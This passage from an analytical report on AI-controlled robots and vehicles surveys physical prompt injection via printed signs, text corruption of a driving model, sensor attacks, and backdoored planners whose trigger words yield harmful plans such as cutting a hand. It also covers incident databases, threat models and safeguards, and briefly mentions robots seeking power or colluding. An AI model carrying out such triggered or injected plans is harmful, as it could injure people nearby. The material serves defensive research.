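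Attacks using printed text can also work under realistic viewing conditions. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80 per cent in physical tests that varied lighting, blur and viewing angle. The camera was 1 to 5 metres from the text, a reasonable range for a household robot. A car at 13 metres per second covers 5 metres in less than 0.4 seconds. Letters meant to influence the car from 40 metres away would have to be eight times as tall as at 5 metres to look the same size, and people would be more likely to notice them.

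Some attacks use no words. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots that run on large models, separates attacks that work through meaning from those that manipulate images or sensor signals. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026), a printed pattern cut a real robot arm's average success rate on three tasks from 72 to 23 per cent. Retraining the model raised the success rate to 65 per cent with the pattern still in view. The pattern made the arm fail at its task, which is easier than making it perform a movement the attacker chooses.

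In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues aimed lasers, sound and electromagnetic interference at the cameras and microphones of vision-language-action models (VLAs). One of their eight attacks uses sound that people can't hear to feed a false spoken command into the microphone. They tested four VLAs in a simulator and confirmed the weakness on a real robot arm. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but needs specialised equipment near the robot. Training on examples of the attacks made the models more resistant without reducing their performance under normal conditions.

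### Corrupted text in NVIDIA's driving model

NVIDIA designed Alpamayo for driving, so it is closer to a real car's software than the general-purpose models in CHAI. In the ReasonBreak attack on Alpamayo, Teymoorianfard and colleagues garbled only the short text that enters the model with the camera images, and did not use signs. Their attacker could not add new instructions and saw only the model's outputs.

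Such corruption could come from someone with access to the car's text input or from poor speech recognition, so it is partly a reliability problem. Correctly spelled malicious instructions had little effect on Alpamayo, unlike the signs in CHAI.

The researchers compared two versions of the model. One of them, Alpamayo 1.5, was further trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. In open-loop tests, the model predicts a path for recorded footage, but the prediction doesn't affect what happens next. In the simulator, the car follows the predicted path.

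| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop: reasoning changed substantially | 84% | 42% |
| Open loop: path error grew by more than 1 metre | 34% | 12% |
| Simulator: reasoning changed substantially | 48–62% | 40–44% |
| Simulator: car pushed off its proper course | 72% | 48% |

The path attack succeeded more often in the simulator, where the attacker had only one random corruption at each step, than in the open-loop tests, where the attacker had up to 100 tries per scene. Success was defined differently in the two tests. Errors can also build up when the car moves, because each wrong position changes the next set of images.

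Teymoorianfard and colleagues counted an open-loop collision when the predicted path crossed the recorded position of another road user. Among the successful path attacks, the collision rate rose from 9.8 to 15.6 per cent for Alpamayo 1 and from zero to 10.7 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. These increases amount to only about four and two scenes, respectively. The measure is also crude, because a recorded pedestrian can't move to avoid the vehicle.

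In the simulator, successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added three or four collisions. The path attack succeeded in about 36 of the 50 scenes, so about one success in ten led to an additional crash. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even without an attack, which makes its results harder to interpret.

Corrupted text can also make the model reason for longer before it acts. In the open-loop tests, Alpamayo 1's reasoning at least doubled in length in 25 per cent of scenes, and its response time rose with the length. A car moving at 13 metres per second travels another 13 metres for each second of delay. An attacker without access to the text input may be able to cause a similar delay through text in a robot's surroundings, a danger that *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines.

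Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested a defence that cleans up spelling, capitals and punctuation before the text reaches the model. It roughly halved the overall success rate for reasoning attacks, from 84 to 43 per cent, and adds almost no delay. The cleaner corrects words against a small fixed vocabulary, so it could wrongly change an unfamiliar street name. It also doesn't stop attacks through signs. The researchers did not test it against attackers who knew about it, and none of these tests used a real car.

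### Poisoned training and hidden triggers

A backdoor attack starts before the robot reaches its owner. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models that plan household tasks. These planners take only text, so the experiment did not test VLMs.

Many robots send their requests to a large model on a central server. A developer can adapt it to a kitchen, for example, by training a soft prompt, which is a small set of numbers placed in front of every request. The central model stays unchanged. In MuTRAP, the attacker either supplies poisoned training examples or takes part in training the soft prompt. Either way, the planner learns to produce a harmful plan whenever a request contains one of several unusual trigger words.

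The attacker also has to get a trigger word into a request once the robot is in use. A stranger who can't give the robot commands would have to persuade its owner to say the word. This makes the attack harder than putting up a sign. But a supplier who sold the same soft prompt to many customers could create the same fault in every robot that uses it.

The researchers tested seven models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. With two triggers per model, success scores ranged from 97.3 to 100 per cent. The scoring gave partial credit for each step of the harmful plan, such as finding a knife, picking it up and cutting a hand. Even at the lowest score, at least 92 per cent of the plans must have contained all the steps. Without a trigger, harmful steps almost never appeared. In a household simulator, five poisoned models completed everyday tasks slightly more often, on average,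 than models with clean training.

Using several triggers gives the attacker a spare if someone discovers one, but it can also let unrelated words set off the harmful plan. With ten arbitrarily chosen triggers, an unrelated word did so up to 72 per cent of the time. The researchers' method for choosing triggers reduced this to 2.5 per cent, and even with 20 triggers, the least effective one worked 98 per cent of the time. If the 2.5 per cent rate applied to nonsense words in general, a tester who added a new one to each request would have an even chance of exposing the backdoor within about 28 tries. A robot maker could easily run this test, though a better backdoor might go undetected.

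Al Nahian and colleagues also ran a poisoned planner on a real robot arm with a wheeled base. When they asked it to serve an apple and included a trigger word, it planned to put the apple on a cutting board, pick up a knife and cut a hand. The knife and hand were toys. This shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but one staged run is little evidence of how reliably it would do so in a real kitchen. Van Wonderen (2026), in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, warns of "potentially catastrophic results", which goes well beyond what the robot did.

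A real knife would still be dangerous on a robot arm with a strict force limit. A push of 20 newtons is far below the 140-newton limit for hands in ISO/TS 15066, but applied through 5 centimetres of a fairly blunt edge, 0.05 millimetres wide, it puts a pressure of 800 newtons per square centimetre on the skin. The specification's pressure limits for hands are 300 or less. Most cuts to the hand would rank low on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, but one that severs a tendon can cause lasting disability.

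Al Nahian and colleagues discussed defences but did not test any. One candidate is RoboGuard, because the trigger would not reach the model that writes its safety constraints, so an attacker would have to corrupt that model separately. A simpler measure would be to make the robot's cutting command accept only food, though this would make the robot somewhat less flexible. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) reports that the team has since introduced PROTEA, a system for detecting unsafe plans before a robot carries them out.

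Other backdoors work without a trigger word in the request. Samarakoon and colleagues describe TrojanRobot, an attack on VLM-based robots that uses a physical pattern as its trigger. Once someone has corrupted the training, anyone who can put the pattern in front of the camera could activate the backdoor. *FlowHijack* (2026) tested a backdoor in VLAs on a real robot arm, with ten desk and kitchen tasks such as putting a pencil in a holder. In driving models, researchers have used a faint reflection to trigger very long answers, which delay the model's response.

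### How close the tests come to real traffic

The highest success rates don't necessarily come from the most realistic tests. In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) altered recorded driving videos in ways that were hard for people to see. The attack succeeded 96.5 per cent of the time against one model and 46 to 47 per cent of the time against Dolphins, the driving model that RoboPAIR also attacked.

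They compared the words in each model's descriptions before and after the change. By that measure, "a car slows for a cyclist" and "the vehicle brakes because of one bike" are completely different, even though a driver would do the same thing in both cases. The attacker would also need to alter the car's video feed, and someone with that much access might have easier ways to cause a crash.

| Setting | Experiment | What counted as success |
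|---|---|---|
| Altered recordings | Bin Jahlan and colleagues | A different written answer |
| Recorded scenes or photographs | Driving task of Burbano and colleagues; fruit sorting by Samarakoon and colleagues | The choice the attacker wanted, in text |
| Open-loop prediction | Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Altered reasoning or a less accurate path |
| Simulator in which the machine moves | Burbano and colleagues; Teymoorianfard and colleagues | A landing on the wrong roof, or a car off its course |
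| Small vehicle in a laboratory | Burbano and colleagues | A command to proceed, based on the vehicle's photographs |
| Real robot arm in a laboratory | Al Nahian and colleagues; Lu and colleagues | A harmful movement or a failed task |
| Full-size car with a VLM or VLA, in traffic | None of these studies | Not tested |

Researchers have fooled full-size cars, but through older vision systems. In 2020, the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the camera system in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate. The car did not use a vision-language model.

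None of the studies above documents an attack on a model-driven car on a public road. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because an attacker could remove a sign before investigators arrived, and a swerve without a crash would not lead to a federal crash report.

As with jailbroken robots, researchers could learn more by using a test dummy. They could test the attacks on a closed track, using a complete car with its ordinary sensors and emergency braking switched on.

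## From incident records to a threat model

A threat model is a description of who might cause harm, by what route and with what means, how severe the harm could be, and what obstacles they would face. The cases so far rarely provide all of this information, so an analyst has to combine details from different cases and track how well the evidence supports each one.

### The eight parts

| Part | Question | An answer from the cases |
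|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who causes the harm, and do they mean to? | A driver looking for a dropped phone, who does not |
| Access | What must that person already have? | A password leaked from another website |
| Route | How does their action reach the machine? | A printed sign in front of the camera |
| Physical capability | What can the machine do to a body? | Kick at the height of a child's face |
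| People exposed | Who is within reach, and how often? | Children getting off a school bus |
| Severity | How bad is the likely injury? | Lost teeth |
| Detection | Who or what would notice, and how soon? | Cruise's wheel-rotation check, 5.8 seconds after impact |
| Means of stopping | What would halt the machine in time? | A second operator, whom Uber had removed |

The analyst starts with one record, fills in the parts of the threat model that it establishes and leaves the rest blank. The analyst then changes one or two parts and asks whether the result is still possible. For example, the analyst could replace the museum operator in Xiangyang with a stranger who sends the command through the G1's Bluetooth flaw. The kick happened and Laflamme has demonstrated the break-in, but nobody has combined them, and the museum's robot may not have been a G1.

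Each part of a combined scenario needs its own label. "Observed" means it happened outside a test, "demonstrated" means researchers made it happen in a test, and "conjectured" means neither. A single label for the whole scenario would obscure which parts have weak evidence.

### What the incident databases count

Three public databases are obvious places to look for observed cases, but they define and count incidents differently.

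The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models for most of the processing in its AI incident monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes its cases from news articles, and models sort them into incidents, which caused actual harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. Another model uses three of the articles to write the title and summary and rate the severity. The OECD doesn't independently verify any of this material.

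Someone using OECD's incident records to count robot attacks on workers could count one malfunction in China as two attacks with injuries, when perhaps nobody was hurt. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that "unexpectedly attacked an engineer" during a test, but attributes its flailing to badly tuned software meant to restore the robot's balance. An entry dated three days later, OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory* (2025), describes a "rogue" robot that was attached to a crane and trying to free itself. The two entries probably describe the same event. Both list physical injury as a harm, though neither describes an injured person.

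The monitor looks for duplicates by comparing each new summary with the ten most similar earlier ones. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. This is a serious weakness for physical accidents, because investigators often publish their findings months later. The kick in Xiangyang happened in November 2025, but OECD dates its entry to August 29, 2026, when the press was covering the case. The entry describes the girl as "seriously injured", although her injuries would probably rank at the bottom of the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

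Text from one event can also end up in the entry for another. OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026) is about a trade show in Beijing, but the reason given for including it is that a robot store attendant reacted aggressively to a push. That description matches the event in OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026).

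Human editors run the AI Incident Database. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists what an entry needs: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a credible near-harm, and adequate evidence. It must also be probable that the same harm would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. Editors record what sources allege and do not decide who is right. For example, their entry on the boy kicked in Urumqi rightly leaves the cause open, because nobody has established it.

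The editors normally exclude proof-of-concept attacks that caused no harm. RoboPAIR and BT6's robot dog demonstration would therefore count as "issues", a separate category for dangers that have not yet led to an incident. Searching the incidents alone would miss nearly everything researchers have learned about jailbroken robots.

The treatment of safeguards is a bigger problem for threat modelling. An event counts as a near-harm if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. This rule is reasonable for an archive of harm, but it leaves out many cases where detection and automatic stopping worked. The collection therefore mostly contains failures of those safeguards and can't be used to work out how often they succeed.

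The Machine Record counts some official actions as cases. It has a separate entry, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, for the agency's November 2026 query about Waymo and school buses, and the "date of incident" is the day the query opened. The entry is labeled "No harm" and relies on three press reports. One of its links to saved copies leads to an article about phone chargers. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, the query would be a response to the earlier violations, not a new incident. The same violations could therefore count as one case, two, or more than twenty, depending on the counting rules.

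All three databases depend heavily on what becomes public. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented. For example, a robot in a clown wig that kicks a child is more likely to make the news than a warehouse robot that breaks someone's ankle.

The incident counts can't be converted into rates without exposure data, which are missing. These data would show how many machines were in use, for how long and how close to people. Workplace records have a similar gap. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* points out that robot injuries lack standard codes, which makes their frequency hard to establish.

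An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, sensibly uses the monitor to study media coverage, which it divides into 14 themes. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference talk about OECD's data, reports that incidents are increasing in number but remain a stable share of all AI-related events in the news. This share adjusts for how much journalists write about AI, but not for how many robots are in use.

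The databases are still useful for finding cases. One well-sourced entry is enough to move part of a threat model from "conjectured" to "observed", if the analyst reads the underlying reports and not just the summary.

### Zero cases in 10,000 robot-years

No outsider is known to have injured someone with a hijacked humanoid. This is more reassuring the more humanoids have been used. If such injuries happen independently at a constant rate of λ per robot-year (one robot in use for one year), the chance of seeing none in T robot-years is e^(−λT).

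Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives λT = ln 20, or about 3. With no injuries in 10,000 robot-years, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3 per 10,000 robot-years. If the true rate were higher, the probability of at least one injury would have been more than 95 per cent.

*When a Robot Kicks a Child* (Nisevic and Ge, 2026) puts worldwide humanoid installations at about 16,000 in 2025 and cites a forecast of more than 100,000 cumulative installations by 2027. If companies installed the 2025 robots evenly over the year, those robots had about 8,000 robot-years of use by the end of it. Even if there were no injuries in 10,000 robot-years, the upper bound on the injury rate would allow for 30 injuries a year among 100,000 robots.

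The calculation also assumes that every injury gets reported. If only one in five did, the bound would rise to 15 per 10,000 robot-years.

The assumption of independence does not hold when a whole fleet shares a fault. Suppose 10,000 robots have the same flaw, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that someone exploits it. If exploiting it makes 1 per cent of the robots injure someone, there would be 100 injuries in a year when the flaw is exploited and none in other years, an average of 5 per 10,000 robot-years. That is above the supposed upper bound of 3, even though 95 per cent of years would have no injuries.

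When vehicles share a flaw, a year of the whole fleet's operation is closer to one observation than to 10,000. After one year without an exploit, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the annual probability of one is 95 per cent, so that year provides almost no information about the risk. After five such years, the bound is still 45 per cent, and the software will have changed by then.

Past incidents are an even worse guide to future ones when attackers adapt. In December 2023, security researchers showed how to bypass the camera PIN on Ecovacs's robot vacuums, and the following May intruders hijacked several of the machines. The quiet years before that research were a poor basis for predicting the hijackings, whether or not the intruders learned from it.

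### How the analysis changes when someone attacks

Hazard analysis estimates how often a failure will coincide with a dangerous situation. Suppose a steering fault occurs once in 10 million hours, and the car spends 1 per cent of its time where the fault would be dangerous. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in a billion hours. An intruder who already controls the steering can wait for the dangerous situation, so the 1 per cent factor no longer reduces the risk.

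The ISO 26262 grades show the same effect. If a car loses steering support on a mountain road with an unfenced drop, going over the edge would probably kill its occupants (severity S3). The car is seldom on such a road (exposure E2), and most drivers could correct the drift (controllability C2). The sum is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, which is ASIL A, the least strict level. An attacker who picks the moment can in effect raise the exposure to E4, and one who also suppresses the warning and steers against the driver raises the controllability grade to C3. The sum is then 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D, the strictest level.

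This is only an illustration, because ISO 26262 does not cover attacks. Applying it to all attacks would also make the grades less useful. If every attack gets E4 and C3, the grade depends only on severity: S1 gives B, S2 gives C and S3 gives D. An attack that a teenager could carry out from home would get the same grade as an equally severe one that needs a team of experts and a month alone with the car.

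The cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434 from 2021, therefore has analysts rate how feasible an attack is. They first list what needs protection, such as the steering commands, and describe how someone could compromise it. They rate the possible damage separately for safety, money, operation and privacy. Then they trace the paths an attacker could take and rate the feasibility of each. Damage and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the maker decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

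An annex to the standard describes one way to score feasibility, where a higher total means a harder attack. The table applies this method to a Bluetooth flaw in a humanoid robot. The ratings are assumptions made for this example, and the standard was not written for robots.

| Difficulty | Finding the flaw | Using published instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 17 (one to six months) | 0 (a day or less) |
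| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
| Opportunity | 4 (has to get within range) | 4 (has to get within range) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 27 | 7 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High |

The robot is the same in both columns, but its makers could correctly rate the attack as barely feasible one week and highly feasible the next, after someone posts the instructions. The rating therefore needs a date, and the makers have to revise it whenever a new method becomes public. It is safer to plan from the start for attackers who only need to follow published instructions.

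### How many attacks researchers tested on real robots

An attack described as "demonstrated" may have produced anything from a written answer to movement by a real machine. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 58 attacks and 61 defences up to August 15, 2026, and lists how researchers tested each one. At least 16 of the 58 attacks, or 28 per cent, ran on a real robot. Eight targeted vision-language-action models, five targeted language models, two targeted vision-language models, and one targeted robot software that used none of these models.

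Another nine attacks involved a mobile robot, physical scenes or some kind of real-world trial, but the catalogue doesn't make clear whether a robot carried out the attack. Counting them all would raise the share to 43 per cent. Researchers tested most of the others only in simulation.

The catalogue has some errors and gaps. It lists FlowHijack as a simulation, although that attack also ran on a real robot arm. It lists a study of paper notes as a real-robot test, but this may be the study by Samarakoon and colleagues, in which the arm never moved. It omits MuTRAP, the backdoor that led a robot to use a toy knife on a toy hand. The true share could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 28 per cent, but it is clearly a minority.

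Liu and colleagues classify each attack by the earliest point at which the attacker makes something in the system untrustworthy. A malicious sign that the camera captures correctly is an attack through the surroundings, whereas a laser that corrupts the picture is an attack through the sensor. Both could cause the same collision, but they need different repairs, since a better camera filter would not protect against the sign. This makes the classification a good way to fill in the route in a threat model.

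They also recommend reporting separate success rates for the plan and the physical result, so that a harmful plan the robot fails to carry out does not count as a physical success.

Most of the attacks in the survey target what the robot perceives or the commands it sends to its body. Few go through long-term memory, networks and cloud services, or messages between robots. Liu and colleagues warn that the number of papers measures academic attention, not risk. The known hijackings of home robots support this warning. The Ecovacs intruders apparently got in with stolen passwords and did not need to fool a model.

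### Risks beyond collisions

A threat model built only from past cases will miss harms that robots have not yet had the chance to cause. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, offer a way to look for them. They are concerned with robots that accept open-ended instructions, and they sort the risks into three groups:

- **Contextual hazards** depend on the situation as well as the robot's movement. They range from ordinary collisions to serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaving a blanket on a space heater.
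- **Misalignment** means behaviour that people would not want even though nobody asked for anything harmful. Examples include crushing a bag of crisps, making an offensive gesture and hiding rubbish under a rug. The group also includes robots that seek power or secretly cooperate with one another.
- **Adversarial actors** are people who misuse a robot's normal abilities or attack its training data, sensors or network connections.

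The blanket on the heater is the most useful of these examples because the fire might start an hour after the robot has left the room, so neither a force limit nor a collision sensor would prevent it. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research group called Convergent Robotics, make a similar point about a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. They argue that existing safety standards cover only harm on impact. A threat model for a household robot should therefore cover hazards the robot might leave behind as well as collisions.

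The taxonomy handles careless users less well. Sinha and colleagues group "negligent boundary-pushing" with deliberate weaponisation under adversarial actors. But someone who tries a mildly unsafe request out of curiosity is closer to Tesla's inattentive drivers than to a saboteur, and the remedy is usually a design that stays safe when users behave this way. The taxonomy also doesn't separate documented harms, such as the many recorded collisions, from conjectured ones, such as robots conspiring.

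*The Case for Physical AI Safety*, from a new US non-profit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, argues that such risks deserve much more research. It focuses on robot foundation models, which are general-purpose models that turn plain-language instructions into movement. The main kind is the vision-language-action model (VLA). The paper argues that safety research on robot foundation models is important, neglected and tractable.

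The main argument for this threat's importance is that a capable robot could carry out a harmful plan itself, while a chatbot needs a person to do it. The Institute calls this need a bottleneck and cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" at a storage unit at Miami airport. He gave up waiting for the truck he was supposed to destroy and went home.

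The Institute also points out that robots often run their models on board to avoid delays. Owners or intruders can then alter the model and remove its safeguards, which is much harder with a chatbot on a company's servers. Safeguards trained for conversation also may not work in a robot. In one test the Institute cites, a robot steered by Anthropic's Claude photographed confidential material when a user asked it to.

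As for neglect, the Institute estimates that companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build robot foundation models and humanoids, while to its knowledge dedicated funding for their safety "rounds to zero". The Institute is seeking donations, so it has an interest in this comparison. Some safety work does exist: Liu and colleagues found 61 defences, and Google DeepMind, which builds such models, produced the ASIMOV benchmarks. Still, safety spending could be many times higher than the Institute believes and remain tiny next to $18.7 billion.

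The Institute makes only a modest claim that the problem is tractable. Researchers have already adapted some methods from chatbots and older robots, including ways to inspect and steer a VLA's internal workings, but the Institute does not claim that anyone is close to making these robots safe in general.

The obvious objection is that present robots are too clumsy to do much. The Institute partly concedes this, accepting that today's leading AI systems could more easily get a person to do something than control a robot to do it. The objection is strong against scenarios in which a robot gathers materials and assembles a weapon. No case or experiment described so far comes close to that.

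Robots' clumsiness is a weak reason to dismiss simpler harms. Knocking over an older person, blocking a fire exit or falling on a child takes little dexterity, and a car can injure people without hands. Clumsiness also protects people less as developers improve the robots, as the VLA results in *Look Before You Jump In* showed. The case for funding is therefore reasonable even if one doubts the catastrophic scenarios, but near-term research should concentrate on harms that a clumsy machine can cause.

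### A threat model for a household robot

In this invented scenario, a 35-kilogram humanoid robot tidies the flat of an older woman who lives alone. The robot uses a vision-language model (VLM) to plan its work, connects to its maker's cloud service, and has a stop button on its back. A stranger takes control of the robot and uses it to hurt the woman.

| Part | Entry | Label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
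| Actor | A stranger who wants to hurt the resident | Conjectured | Ecovacs intruders abused owners and chased a dog, but there is no sign that they tried to injure anyone |
| Access | An ordinary customer account and an internet connection | Demonstrated | Unitree's service gave robots' secret keys to any customer with a valid account |
| Route | The cloud service accepts commands for a robot that the sender does not own | Demonstrated | The researcher tokay0 controlled a second Shark vacuum with the first one's certificate |
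| Physical capability | Walk into her, or switch off its motors and fall on her | Conjectured | Laflamme gained full control of a G1's movement computer, but nobody has tested this on a person |
| People exposed | One frail person, often within reach and sometimes asleep | Conjectured | No source gives the hours people spend near home humanoids |
| Severity | A broken hip, usually AIS 3 | Conjectured | The known injuries from humanoids at shows were probably AIS 1 |
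| Detection | She notices strange behaviour but takes it for a glitch | Observed | Daniel Swenson first did this when intruders took over his vacuum |
| Means of stopping | The button works, but the intruder can block the phone app | Conjectured | An attacker could lock out the operator of a Vision 60 robot dog, which is a different machine |

The evidence is strongest for gaining access to the robot and weakest for what happens afterwards. Any overall probability for this scenario would be a guess, because nobody knows how many strangers want to do this or how often the robot would succeed. The maker can decide how to address the access route without that number, because an ownership check on the cloud server takes little effort to add and protects every customer at once.

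Changing the actor in the scenario shows which safeguards work against more than one threat. A visitor could leave a printed note where the camera will see it, or the woman's grandson could talk the robot into a dangerous game. The software could also fail on its own. The ownership check would not help in any of these cases. The robot's weight, its strength and the woman's frailty are the same in all of them, so limits on speed and torque that the main computer can't override would reduce the harm whatever the cause.

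The stop button is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the person at risk has to recognise the danger and then reach the back of a machine that is moving towards her. A button on a cord around her neck would be better, if it worked over a separate radio link that the robot's main computer could not block. A software monitor could react faster than she can, but it needs to be independent of the robot's planner. Liu and colleagues warn that a monitor may share the planner's weaknesses if it is built on the same kind of model or fed the same false information.

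Whatever triggers the stop, the robot should go into a controlled crouch before the power goes off, and the motor drives should keep enforcing their limits until then.

The threat model changes again for a fleet. If 10,000 homes have this robot, the maker will want a way to stop them all after an attack. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet without a network connection may mean visiting each machine, but a permanent connection is a security risk. If a remote stop cut the power, an intruder who controlled it could make every standing robot fall at once. The remote stop should therefore only trigger the controlled crouch, and each robot should check that nobody is underneath before crouching.
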